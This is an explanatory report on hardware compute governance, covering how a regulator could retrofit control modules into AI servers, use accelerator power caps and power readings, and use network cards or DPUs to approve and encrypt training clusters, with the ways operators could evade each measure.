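Suppose the regulator wants to install its own modules in the 25,000 servers that hold 100,000 accelerators. Lenovo's *Install the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM)* requires a technician to power off the server and disconnect the power cords and all external cables. If replacing the module in each server took 15 minutes, the job would take 6,250 hours, or about three years of work for one person.

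The regulator's module, if it followed the Argus sequence, would start in this order:

1. The motherboard supplies power once the module is fully seated. The *DC-SCI Pin Definition* requires shorter contacts for power and presence detection than for ground, so that ground connects first.
2. The root of trust checks its own firmware, then the BMC's and then the host's. If the main copy fails the check, it tries a backup, and if the BMC's backup fails too, the BMC stays off.
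3. The BMC reads an identification chip on the motherboard. It can also demand cryptographic proof of the motherboard's identity, but this step is optional.
4. If the board is compatible, the module switches on the motherboard's power and later permits the host to start.

The regulator would add a fifth step, in which the module signs and sends out the firmware hashes, the motherboard's identity and the accelerators' serial numbers. The regulator would also have to supply suitable host firmware for every motherboard model. If an Argus module does not recognize the board, it halts normal startup and enters a minimal mode with the fans at 80 percent.

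Now the operator puts the old module back. Its firmware still carries a valid signature from the manufacturer, so the root of trust accepts it. The motherboard does not block the module either, because the optional cryptographic check lets the module verify the motherboard but not the reverse. The server starts, and the accelerators work as they did before the regulator intervened.

The regulator would first notice that the reports had stopped. Servers under repair also stop reporting, so the regulator would need another measurement to tell whether a server was still running. Nvidia gives a cooling capacity of 120 kilowatts for a GB200 rack with 18 compute trays, or roughly 6.7 kilowatts per tray including its share of other equipment. A thousand trays running with their old modules could draw nearly 7 megawatts, which a meter at the building would pick up. Ten trays would draw about 67 kilowatts,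 or 0.04 percent of the site's load, and could easily go unnoticed.

The cover switch may help, since a small battery lets it record an opening even when the server has no power. However, the battery is on the motherboard and the record is in the module's memory, so pulling the module out cuts power to that memory and erases the record. The regulator's firmware could treat blank memory as a warning when the module next starts, although a flat battery would also leave the memory blank.

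Inspectors could also check that the modules are present and their seals unbroken. Without seals, an operator given two days' notice of an inspection might reinstall every module in time, because 200 technicians could refit all 25,000 in about 31 hours. The numbered reports would still show a gap, unless the operator had kept the regulator's modules running on other motherboards. A module that accepts an identification number without cryptographic proof could keep sending plausible reports from the wrong machine.

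Preventing the swap is harder than detecting it. Argus has an internal latch, so removing the module requires opening the case, which the server's owner can easily do. For stronger protection, the motherboard could require a signature from the module before accepting the enable signal. An update might let the motherboard's logic chip do this, if the chip has enough capacity and a safe place to store a key. But the connector includes a link for reprogramming that chip, so the chip would also have to reject unsigned changes from the old module. The alternatives are a tamper-responsive enclosure around the tray, or accelerators cryptographically paired with the regulator's module so that they don't work without it.

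### What an open design can prove

A company might let its own technicians reach the host remotely through a BMC, but it would probably not give a foreign government the same access. Operators therefore have reason to be wary of a regulator's module. The main argument for open designs is that each party can check the module for hidden functions without trusting the others' engineers. For example, a regulator could leave out the remote console, and the operator could confirm this from the design.

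Engineers have already built much of what this would require. Antmicro's *Modular open source FPGA SoC DC-SCM 2.1 reference design* (2025) presents a fully open-source reference platform combining a processor with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. By April 2026, the module had controlled a server's fans and read its temperature sensors in a demonstration described in Antmicro's *Improvements to DC-SCM 2.1 reference platform* (2026). These are basic management functions, and a governance module would need much more testing.

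An open board can still contain closed chips. Project Argus is presented as an open design and includes the files needed to recreate the board, but its specification excludes proprietary details of the BMC chip, the root-of-trust chip and the logic chip's communication protocol. An inspector could trace every wire between these chips without learning what happens inside them. Using OpenTitan would make the root of trust open as well, but the BMC, a much larger chip, would remain closed.

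Even a fully open design does not prove that a factory built a given unit to it. Firmware is the easiest part to check. If the build process always gives the same result, inspectors can compile the published code and compare the hash of the build with the one in the device's signed report. But they still have to trust the chip that computes and signs the hash, because software checks cannot detect whether someone altered that chip during manufacture.

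Petrie and Aarne propose scanning randomly selected chips and comparing them with the design. If a fraction *f* of the modules contains an altered chip and inspectors scan *n* modules, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, assuming that a scan always reveals the change. If 1 percent of the 25,000 modules are altered, inspectors who scan 300 have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only ten are altered, the chance falls to 11 percent. Ten modules govern 40 accelerators, too few to matter much for a rule about large training runs, so a sample of 300 would be adequate for that purpose. It would be much less useful to an operator worried about espionage, since one altered module in the right server might be enough for a spy.

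Scanning also cannot show whether the factory kept a copy of a module's private key. A module whose key had been copied would still match the design, and anyone with the copy could forge its reports. The parties could require each chip to generate its key internally, and they could send representatives to watch the factory register the matching public keys. This would make copying harder, but it would add another stage of production for them to supervise.

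Using FPGAs would make some hardware tampering less practical. Petrie and Aarne point out that an FPGA's regular structure may be easier to inspect than an ordinary chip's. Engineers can also arrange the same logic in many ways, so a manufacturer would struggle to plant a modification that worked in all of them. The FPGA's configuration needs the same protection as firmware, because anyone who could replace it could change the control.

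They also propose putting processors from three manufacturers in each device and having them run the same instructions. If one processor's result differed, the device would go with the other two, so a single dishonest manufacturer could not approve a forbidden job. That manufacturer might still be able to sabotage the accelerator, and Petrie and Aarne warn that using more suppliers could increase this risk.

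## Power capping as a throttle on installed servers

If a BMC or control module can only switch a server on or off, a regulator has to answer even a minor violation with a shutdown. A power cap is a milder measure that limits how many watts an accelerator can draw, slowing it whenever its job would need more. Data center accelerators generally have this function already, so a cap requires no new parts.

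Operators also cap power for their own reasons. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, mention that their computing center limits its Nvidia H200s to 600 watts instead of the standard 700. They also explain that large cloud companies install more servers than their electricity supply could support at full load, and rely on caps to stay within that supply during rare peaks.

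### How a power limit works

An accelerator continually measures its own power draw. When the draw exceeds the limit, a controller lowers the voltage and clock frequency of the arithmetic units until the draw falls below the limit. When the job becomes lighter, the controller raises them again.

Most of the savings come from dynamic power, which the chip uses to switch its transistors. Dynamic power is roughly proportional to *V*²*f*, where *V* is the voltage and *f* the clock frequency. A slower clock also allows a lower voltage, so power falls faster than speed. Suppose an accelerator draws 700 watts, of which 500 are dynamic power and 200 go to memory and other parts. If the controller lowers the frequency by 20 percent and the voltage by 10 percent, dynamic power falls to 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648 of its former value, or 324 watts. The accelerator now draws 524 watts, 25 percent less than before,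 and its arithmetic is 20 percent slower.

This advantage disappears at low power limits, because the voltage cannot fall below a certain minimum and memory power hardly falls at all. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) found that the memory clock of the H100 and H200 stayed the same at every limit they tried. The H200's memory alone could draw about 220 watts. With a 200-watt limit, the H200 drew about 250 watts in a memory-heavy test, probably because the controller had nothing left to reduce.

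### Who can reset the limit

Administrators can set or enforce a limit in several places, and the owner controls most of them.

| Place | What it does | Who can reset it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver tool on the host | Sets a limit for each accelerator | Anyone with administrator rights on the host |
| Accelerator firmware | Holds the default limit and the range other tools may choose from | Whoever can sign the firmware, normally the accelerator's maker |
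| BMC, through Redfish | Sets a limit over the management network, if the server supports it | Anyone with administrator rights on the BMC |
| Power-brake signal | Forces the accelerator to a much lower clock through a wire | Whoever controls the circuit that drives the wire |
| Rack power unit | Measures the rack's draw and can cut the supply | The operator's facility staff |

The driver tool is the easiest to use but the weakest control, because the owner can undo its setting with one command. A limit set through the BMC is somewhat stronger. Nvidia's software distinguishes the limit an administrator requests from the one the GPU enforces, which may be lower because another controller has set its own, so a host administrator can't necessarily override the BMC. But the owner usually administers the BMC too, and a governance agent running on it would depend on firmware with a poor security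 record.

The power brake protects the server in an emergency, such as when a power supply fails. On Nvidia GPUs it cuts the core clock to half or less. It acts quickly but can't be set to a chosen wattage. A regulator's module could use the brake if the motherboard connected its wire to the module, although an owner who opened the server could disconnect it.

A rack power unit cannot change an accelerator's clock. If the rack draws too much power, the unit can raise an alarm or cut the supply, but other software has to lower each accelerator's power limit. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) notes that the H100 and Intel's Gaudi 2 supported power limits only for each accelerator, not for a whole rack.

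Operators would prefer a limit shared among accelerators, because a busy one could use power that others leave unused. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) describes this approach within one server, where GPUs doing different work receive unequal shares of a 4,800-watt budget. A shared limit would be less effective as a restriction, because the owner could give most of the power to the job that the regulator wanted to slow down. A regulator would do better to set a limit for each accelerator.

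The most secure place for that limit is the accelerator's firmware. If the manufacturer lowered the maximum in a signed update, neither the driver nor the BMC could raise it again. This requires the manufacturer's help, and an owner with physical access might still make the power sensor read too low.

The range of usable power limits varies by GPU model. Researchers have set limits from 200 to 700 watts on the H100 and H200. AMD's MI300X goes up to 750 watts, but limits below 400 watts did not work reliably, according to *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026). *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) gives power ratings of 1,000 watts for Nvidia's newer B200 and 1,100 watts for the B300. A regulator would also need to know the lowest limit each GPU model accepts, which Nvidia's driver can report, and to test whether that limit works.

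### Measured effects on training

The most extensive measurements of training come from Emerald AI, a company that makes data centers' power use more flexible. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) did 131 training runs on up to 32 H200s, testing 25 combinations of model, task and settings at several power limits each. For each limit, they divided the percentage fall in power by the percentage fall in throughput, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed per second. They then averaged these ratios for each combination.

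The average ratio was above 1 in all 25 cases, ranging from 1.10 to 2.67, so power always fell faster than throughput. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median was 1.27. That is close to the ratio in the example above, where a 25 percent power reduction slowed arithmetic by 20 percent. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had a median of 1.43 in pretraining and 2.10 in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.

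Colangelo and colleagues attribute the differences to how the H200 enforces a power limit. The chip slows its arithmetic units but leaves the memory clock almost unchanged, so jobs that spend more time waiting for memory slow down less. A cap would therefore restrict the pretraining of a large dense model more than the fine-tuning of a mixture-of-experts model. It would be of little use to a regulator worried about someone fine-tuning a dangerous capability into an existing model. Each run lasted only 30 minutes, and a job on thousands of accelerators may behave differently.

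*AI Application Benchmarking* gives absolute numbers for one model, Meta's LLaMA 3 8B, in pretraining and inference. The table shows each GPU's throughput at 700 watts and the share of it that remained at two lower power limits.

| Power limit | H100, training | H200, training | H100, inference | H200, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W (tokens per second) | 30,271 | 34,107 | 2,191 | 2,418 |
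| 400 W | 82% | 65% | 84% | 75% |
| 200 W | 32% | 26% | 36% | 24% |

At 400 watts, which is 57 percent of 700, both GPUs kept clearly more than 57 percent of their throughput. At 200 watts, or 29 percent, the H200 kept less than 29 percent. A regulator would also need a different limit for each accelerator model. The H200 trained faster than the H100 at 700 watts but about 10 percent slower at 400, so a single limit would penalize the newer chip more.

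### Measured effects on inference

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and mostly waits for the model's parameters to arrive from memory. A power cap slows arithmetic but not memory, so it may have no effect on decode.

Ma and colleagues tested power caps on an H200 GPU with models of about 4 billion parameters. In most of their decode tests, the GPU drew between 147 and 292 watts, and throughput changed by less than 3 percent across limits from 280 to 700 watts. But when it processed a large batch of requests with long answers, the GPU drew nearly 700 watts with some models, and a 280-watt limit cut throughput by up to 44 percent.

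Throughput can drop abruptly as the power limit is lowered. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), Blackwell GPUs answering a single request produced about 48 tokens per second at any limit from 400 to 600 watts. At 300 watts, throughput fell by a factor of 3.1. A regulator that lowered the limit gradually might see no effect for a long time, then effectively disable the service with one more reduction.

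Operators can influence where that point lies. *AI Application Benchmarking* used the largest batches that ran reliably, which may explain why its H200 lost 25 percent of its inference throughput at 400 watts. A similar limit could leave a chatbot with few simultaneous users almost unaffected while slowing a busy service about as much as a training run. Power caps therefore cannot reliably separate training from inference, and limits on the bandwidth between servers target that difference more directly.

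### How many extra accelerators restore the loss

An owner can make up for a cap by using more accelerators. If each accelerator processes *T*₀ tokens per second at full power and *T*₁ under the cap, the owner needs *T*₀/*T*₁ times as many to keep the same total throughput.

An H200 pretraining LLaMA 3 8B processes 34,107 tokens per second without a power limit and 22,286 with a 400-watt limit, a ratio of 1.53. An owner of 10,000 H200s would therefore need about 5,300 more under the same limit to restore the original throughput. For H100s the ratio is 1.22, so an owner of 10,000 would need about 2,200 more. With a 200-watt limit, the H200 owner would need 28,300 more.

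These are minimum figures, because *AI Application Benchmarking* measured training on four GPUs in one server. As a cluster grows, its accelerators spend more time exchanging data, so each additional one contributes a little less. The owner would also have to buy servers and network equipment, and a regulator with a register of accelerators would probably notice 5,300 new ones.

Electricity supply would not necessarily prevent an operator from offsetting a power cap with more accelerators. At their limits, 10,000 H200s at 700 watts each draw 7.0 megawatts, whereas 15,300 at 400 watts each could do the same work with 6.1 megawatts. The extra servers would use part of the power saved.

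For the industry as a whole, a power cap amounts to a delay. If a 400-watt limit applied to every accelerator and all of them responded like the H200, installed computing power would have to grow by a factor of 1.53 to restore the world's earlier training capacity. If it keeps growing by Epoch AI's factor of 2.3 a year, that would take about six months. Recovering from a 200-watt limit would take about 19 months. These estimates assume that buyers don't order more accelerators to compensate, though they probably would.

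### Rate and total

Total computing is the number of accelerators multiplied by their average speed and running time, and a power cap limits only the speed. An owner can make up for the lower speed by running the accelerators for longer, even without buying more. Laws such as the EU's AI Act set their thresholds in total operations, so a cap alone cannot keep a model below them.

*Apertus* (2025) describes training an open language model with 70 billion parameters on Nvidia Grace-Hopper modules limited to 660 watts each. The training required about 6.74 × 10^24 operations, which the developers estimate 4,096 modules could complete in about 90 days. At the same pace, the cluster would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 134 days. A stricter limit that halved the speed would extend this to 267 days. The developers assumed an average draw of 560 watts, so the 660-watt limit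 probably did not slow the training much.

To restrict total computation, a regulator would also have to limit the number of accelerators and how long they run. Expiring permits could limit running time by shutting a server down after a set period. A power cap could be useful without these other limits if the goal is delay. For instance, a regulator could slow a cluster down while investigating a dispute over whether its developer had broken a rule, and later restore full speed without interrupting any job.

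### Finer throttles on the die

Under a power cap, the accelerator's controller determines what to slow down. Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton University investigated more selective throttles in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). They want a response that falls between normal operation and full shutdown, and that an AI system controlling the host software could not undo.

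They simulated an Nvidia A100 running the large matrix multiplications typical of prefill and the smaller ones typical of decode. They then cut one resource at a time to an eighth of its original level, or made one delay eight times as long. The interconnect in the table is the on-chip network that links the processor cores to the L2 cache, a shared store of recently used data.

| Change in the simulated A100 | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
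|---|---|---|
| Interconnect clock at one eighth | 87% | 59% |
| L2 cache clock at one eighth | 70% | 30% |
| Memory clock at one eighth | 60% | 68% |
| L2 cache delay eight times as long | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache size at one eighth, by reducing its associativity | 80% | 3% |

Slowing the memory had a large effect on decode, while power caps on the H200 usually had almost none. The sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable, because an eightfold reduction in memory speed is much more severe than a 280-watt limit and the A100 results come from a simulator. But the results support the explanation that power caps barely affect decode because they do not slow the memory.

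Ma, Forzani and colleagues consider clock changes too blunt and prefer throttles that target one phase of inference, such as a longer cache delay for decode or a smaller cache for prefill. Like prefill, training relies on large matrix multiplications, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too, but they simulated only inference. Each of their four proposed throttles would add at most about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit), which is negligible on a chip with billions of transistors.

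However, these throttles are circuits on the die, so they cannot be retrofitted. Their security also depends on being on the die. Ma, Forzani and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the host's software and have physical access to the chip but cannot alter its circuits, and they give the throttles no interface that software can reach. A power cap is available on accelerators already in use because it has such interfaces, but the owner can use them too.

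### Power readings as evidence of use

To check a developer's report after the fact, a regulator would need a power meter, because a power cap does not record what an accelerator has done. A meter records energy use without slowing the accelerator.

Estimating computation from energy use is difficult, though. The Apertus developers estimated that their training run used about 5 gigawatt-hours. With that energy, an H200 drawing 700 watts and running at its theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations per second could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, almost four times as many as the actual run. An inspector with only the electricity meter could not determine whether the developer had crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

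The conversion between power and computation also depends on the chip and the job. Zand and colleagues ran the image-recognition model ConvNeXt on Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs. The B200 processed 8.8 images per joule and the newer B300 processed 2.9, apparently because Nvidia's software was not yet well adapted to the B300. At its highest speed on this job, the B300 drew 36 percent of its rated power, compared with 95 percent on another image model. Ujeniya and colleagues found that the values in the input data alone could change a GPU's power draw by up to 100 watts.

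A cap would distort the conversion further. If the H200s in *AI Application Benchmarking* drew exactly their permitted power, they processed about 49 tokens per joule at 700 watts and 56 at 400 watts. An owner with a fixed energy allowance could therefore get about 14 percent more training from it by voluntarily lowering the power limit.

Recognizing training from the pattern of power use would avoid some of these problems, but its reliability is unknown because no false positive rates have been published. In the closest evidence Ansari cited in April 2026, classifiers that combined power with network traffic and accelerator activity identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguised their jobs.

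Even a classifier with 95 percent accuracy could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs of interest, and the classifier misclassifies 5 percent of each kind of job. It would flag 95 of those runs and 495 other jobs, so about one alarm in six would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a question for the operator, but not if it triggers a shutdown.

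Better data are becoming available, such as *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of power readings taken every 100 milliseconds from GPUs fine-tuning language models. It also illustrates a limitation of built-in sensors, which on the A100 and H100 measure power during only part of the running time and may average their readings, which can hide brief changes.

A separate sensor outside the accelerator, as in the flexHEG prototype, could capture more detail. Petrie and Aarne suggest that power readings could help identify types of jobs and reveal unusual ones. They also think the readings are hard to falsify without physically changing the hardware, which makes them useful for checking other reports. If an owner's software reported that a cluster was idle while the meter showed several megawatts, the regulator would have good reason to inspect.

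Power readings are better evidence that a cluster is idle, as an agreed pause in training might require, than that a busy cluster is doing only permitted work. An owner can easily make accelerators draw extra power by giving them pointless work, but cannot train a large model without using a lot of electricity. Inspectors would still have to make sure that no cable bypassed the meter.

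## The network card or DPU as a gatekeeper on the data path

Network cards give better evidence than power meters of which accelerators are working on the same job, because accelerators in different racks exchange their results through the cards. A power meter can show that a data center is busy, but not which accelerators are working together. A card can also block traffic, so a regulator who controlled the cards could decide which accelerators may form a cluster. Cloud companies already use data processing units (DPUs) in a similar way to control what their customers' servers can reach.

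### The boundary between a DPU and its host

The host server controls an ordinary network card, but a DPU's own processor cores can take control of the network connection. Nvidia's *Modes of Operation* describes three settings for its BlueField cards.

| Mode | What controls the network connection | What a host administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | The host | Use and configure the card as an ordinary network card |
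| DPU mode | The card's own cores | Send traffic through the card, change its mode and update its firmware |
| Zero-trust mode | The card's own cores | Send traffic through the card, but not change its mode or firmware |

In DPU mode, the host has no network access when the server starts. The card opens the connection only after its cores have loaded a set of rules. The cores can then check the first packet of each new exchange and let the card's built-in switch pass the rest directly. This is fast, but the card's software doesn't inspect the later packets.

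Software on the card's cores would struggle to examine every packet. Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCENIC* that a card running at 200 gigabits per second has about 167 nanoseconds for each full-size packet, which they consider too little for embedded processors. At 400 gigabits per second, the speed of each cluster network card in an NVL72, the time falls to about 84 nanoseconds. A DPU's software can therefore decide whether two machines may communicate, but dedicated circuits have to handle anything that affects every packet, such as encryption.

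Zero-trust mode protects the DPU from the host's administrators. The DPU looks like a standard network card to the host, according to Nvidia's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026). Data center staff manage the card over a separate network, through the card's own BMC.

The same guide describes Argus, a program that runs on the card and inspects the host's memory. It can list the host's running processes and compute a hash of each program without installing anything on the host. A regulator could use this to check whether the host was running an approved training program. But owners would object for the same reason they would object to a BMC that can enter the operating system.

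### Amazon's Nitro cards

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses this kind of separation on a large scale. Every new type of server it has introduced for rent since the beginning of 2018 uses its Nitro system. Customers' programs run on the main board, while all network and storage traffic passes through Nitro cards, which are separate computers with Amazon's own chips and firmware.

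AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains how the main card, called the Nitro Controller, also controls the rest of the server. When the server starts, a security chip on the main board keeps the host processors and any BMC from running until the controller has verified its own firmware and then theirs. The chip also prevents the host processors from rewriting firmware, even if a customer rents the whole machine and runs no Amazon software on it. A regulator's card would benefit from similar powers, since it could then check the BMC as well as the network.

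Recent Nitro cards encrypt traffic between servers on a customer's virtual private network, and AWS reports no loss of performance. The unencrypted keys exist only in the cards' protected memory, where neither Amazon's staff nor the customer can read them. An encrypted training cluster would need much the same functions.

Independent evidence about Nitro's security is favorable but limited. In 2023, the security company NCC Group reviewed claims about Nitro's administrative interfaces and the processes Amazon uses to develop and manage them. According to AWS (2026), the review affirmed all of the claims. AWS also reports a mathematical proof that the code handling the controller's network commands has no memory safety errors. Such a proof would be valuable for a governance card too, because Nvidia's security team found memory handling flaws, among other weaknesses, in AMI's BMC firmware.

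### Binding the operator

Zero-trust mode and Nitro protect a cloud company from its customers, but compute governance has to bind the company itself, which administers the cards. On a BlueField card, an administrator logged in to the card's own operating system can turn zero-trust mode off, and Nvidia's documentation lists no way to lock that setting. After a restart, the administrator can put the card in NIC mode, in which the cores of a BlueField-3 are inactive and so cannot enforce anything.

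AWS says its own operators also have no mechanism for accessing a customer's server. However, Amazon designs the chips, writes the firmware and signs the updates, so it could still change how the cards behave. A regulator would therefore need its own signing key for the cards' updates, as it would for an agent on a BMC.

Governance would also change how the cards communicate. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro components never start a connection to another system during normal operation. They wait for commands and return results, which gives attackers fewer ways to attack them. A card that had to request a regulator's permission before joining a cluster would break this rule. The operator could avoid this by using a relay, as with BMC reports.

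### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne point out that an interlock that handles everything entering or leaving the accelerator can treat the accelerator as a black box. The interlock's designers need little information from the accelerator's manufacturer and can adapt the interlock to a new accelerator more quickly.

The main drawback of an interlock is that it has to keep up with all the traffic it controls, so the operator may have to upgrade it when networks become faster. A passive sensor could stay in place for longer. Petrie and Aarne suggest an easier version that only reads data from a buffer on the path and leaves encryption to other hardware.

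An interlock could be part of the accelerator's die, a separate chip beside it, part of its memory, or a component that relays network traffic. Only the last option is practical for a retrofit, and the network card is the obvious candidate. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card, for example, handles 800 gigabits per second and has programmable processors and encryption hardware.

But a network card is only a partial interlock, because the host processors' instructions to the accelerators bypass it, as does the data that accelerators in the same rack exchange over NVLink. The card can control which servers work together over the scale-out network, but not what an accelerator computes.

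### Forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol in which each card encrypts its outgoing data so that only approved cards can read it. The cards first exchange session keys using public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a card's public key but only the card's private key can decrypt it. This method is too slow for training traffic, so the cards encrypt the traffic with AES-GCM, which is much faster and also detects changes to the data.

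Suppose an owner wants to train a model on 1,024 accelerators, each with its own network card. The cluster would form in seven steps:

1. The owner declares which cards will send data to which others, with a unique identity for each card.
2. Each card uses this declaration to list its recipients.
3. Each card gets its recipients' public keys. It can request them from an outside governance system, which also returns a signed approval and may set limits on bandwidth or time. In a decentralized version, the card finds the keys in a local table and needs no approval.
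4. Each card generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
5. The card encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. The recipients load the approved keys into their encryption hardware and can now decrypt the training traffic.

Each card uses one session key for everything it sends, because accelerators often send the same data to many others. The cluster therefore needs 1,024 session keys, one per card. If every card communicated with every other and used a separate key for each recipient, the cluster would need more than a million.

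The disadvantage is that every recipient holds the sender's session key, so attackers who compromised one card could read or forge data from every card that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that cards occasionally use their private keys to sign a summary of what they have sent. This would expose forged data but would not prevent eavesdropping.

Some network switches also perform part of the computation, for example by adding up results from several accelerators as they pass through. A switch cannot do this with data it cannot decrypt. So either the owner would have to give up the function, which might slow training, or the regulator would have to extend the protocol to the switches and trust them with keys.

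### What a verifier could learn and restrict

If a regulator had to approve each cluster's planned connections, it would have a record of them before the job started. It could reject clusters above a certain size or issue approvals that expire after 30 days. The owner could not connect another 500 accelerators later without new approval, because the network cards for those accelerators would not have the session keys.

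The decentralized version is more private but gives the regulator less information. The cards could still enforce a fixed list of permitted partners, but nobody outside would automatically learn which clusters the owner had formed.

The cards could also exchange authenticated messages about the job. Petrie and Aarne suggest using these to verify that a regulator approved the training data, or that a model has not exceeded a limit on operations. AES-GCM can prove that a message came from a card in the cluster and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the card counted the operations correctly.

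A list of connections, like a BMC's inventory, does not show whether the accelerators are training a model or answering users' questions. Traffic volume is more informative. Researchers have built DPU prototypes that limit bandwidth between servers to obstruct training while still allowing inference.

An owner might also divide a forbidden cluster into two permitted ones and secretly connect them. Petrie and Aarne list such bridges among the attacks a governance system would face. The cards encrypt data only while it travels between them, so the accelerators in both clusters have readable copies. If a server in each cluster had another network connection, the owner could exchange those copies over it.

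Limits on cluster size do not limit total computation either. An owner could save the model when an approval expired and continue training it under a new approval. The regulator's records would show a series of similar clusters, but not whether they had all trained the same model.

### The cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing power encryption would require. They assume that AES with a 256-bit key takes about 50 operations per byte and that authentication adds half as much again, for a total of 75. They compare this with an H100's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers:

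share of computing power = bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of an H100's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, toward the wider network | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.8 × 10^13 | 3% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 GB/s | 2.3 × 10^14 | 11% |

Their printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but their result of 0.5 percent is correct for 128 gigabytes per second.

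These are order-of-magnitude estimates of the extra circuitry and energy that encryption would need. A separate encryption engine would do the work, so the estimates do not mean that training would be 0.5 or 3 percent slower. Many modern network cards already have such an engine, so encrypting the scale-out network should be practical.

The result is similar for newer accelerators. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) gives an NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second in each direction for every accelerator in an NVL72, or 1,800 in both directions combined. AWS's *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025) puts the 8-bit floating-point performance of 72 such accelerators at 360 petaflops, or 5 × 10^15 operations per second each. Encrypting all NVLink traffic would then take about 2.7 percent of peak computing power. That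 share is modest, but the accelerators themselves would have to do the encryption, and a new network card cannot add it.

Encryption need not cause much delay. With AES-GCM, a card can do most of the calculation before the data arrive, then combine the result with the data in one simple operation. Each encryption uses a number called a nonce, and the card must never use the same nonce twice with the same key, because even one repetition could let an attacker work out the key.

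Petrie and Aarne propose random checks for cards that cannot encrypt all their traffic. Every block of data would carry what looks like a signature, but only some would be real. The sending and receiving cards would share a secret that determines which signatures are real, and the recipient would check a random selection of those. Suppose the sender signs one block in 100 and the recipient checks one in ten of the signed blocks. An attacker who altered 1,000 blocks would have a 37 percent chance of escaping detection, and one who altered 5,000 less than a 1 percent chance. But the data would travel unencrypted, so the cards could no longer prevent an unapproved accelerator from reading it.

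### Traffic that bypasses the card

Encryption on the network cards does not affect jobs that stay on NVLink, and jobs can also stay on NVLink in Amazon's systems, according to AWS's *Use P6e-GB200 UltraServers with Amazon EKS*. If a training job on a single rack used 40 percent of the 360 petaflops that AWS gives for 72 accelerators, it would perform 10^24 operations in about 80 days and reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in 2.2 years. Controls on network cards could therefore be useful for a rule about the largest training runs, but they would miss much of the fine-tuning of existing models and the training of smaller ones.

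A regulator would also have to count every accelerator that NVLink connects to a declared card. Otherwise, an owner could declare one card in each of 14 racks and describe this as a cluster of 14 accelerators. Once data reached a rack, all 72 of its accelerators could process it, for a total of 1,008 across the racks. The connections between racks would be far slower than usual, but they might be fast enough for some jobs.

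A control on some of the network cards would leave the others uncontrolled. In an example from AWS, a server starts with 32 interfaces for its high-speed network and one for ordinary traffic. The regulator would have to cover all of them, since even the front-end cards can carry a lot of traffic. Patel and colleagues put the front-end bandwidth of a GB200 tray at 200 to 800 gigabits per second, depending on configuration. The four cluster cards in a tray provide 1,600, so an owner who moved training traffic to the front-end network might keep as much as half the usual bandwidth.

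The owner could also add a second network card, perhaps in one of the spare drive slots that could otherwise hold a regulator's device. A regulator would need inspections or an enclosure around the tray to rule this out. The BMC's port is too slow to be much of a concern.

### Why training networks often have no DPU

Many AI clusters use DPUs only for north-south traffic. Nvidia describes this as the usual arrangement for cloud companies, which use BlueField cards to separate customers and control their access to services. For traffic among accelerators, Nvidia sells simpler cards called SuperNICs, designed for high bandwidth and low delay. ServeTheHome describes the same division in Supermicro's GB300 racks.

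A DPU's processors can burden a training network. Nvidia's documentation lists lower power consumption and better network performance among the benefits of NIC mode, which turns off a BlueField-3's cores. DPUs also add cost. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2024 that most GB200 buyers would leave out the two BlueField-3 cards in Nvidia's standard tray, since these provided more front-end bandwidth than most buyers needed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had their own front-end cards.

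xAI was an exception. Patel and colleagues reported that it was the only company to have used BlueField-3 widely in an AI cluster, because the first version of Nvidia's Spectrum-X network required the card. But xAI ran the cards in NIC mode. Such a cluster would have been a promising candidate for a retrofit, because it already had DPUs on the training network and an administrator can switch them to DPU mode. A regulator would still have to test how much this slowed training and prevent the owner from switching the cards back.

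In January 2026 Nvidia announced BlueField Astra, another way to extend a DPU's control to the training network, designed for its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. The new BlueField-4 DPU connects directly to the SuperNICs in its tray and sets the rules they enforce in hardware. Nvidia says this gives a DPU control over all network traffic to and from a compute tray for the first time. Training data still travels through the SuperNICs, so the DPU's processors do not have to handle it.

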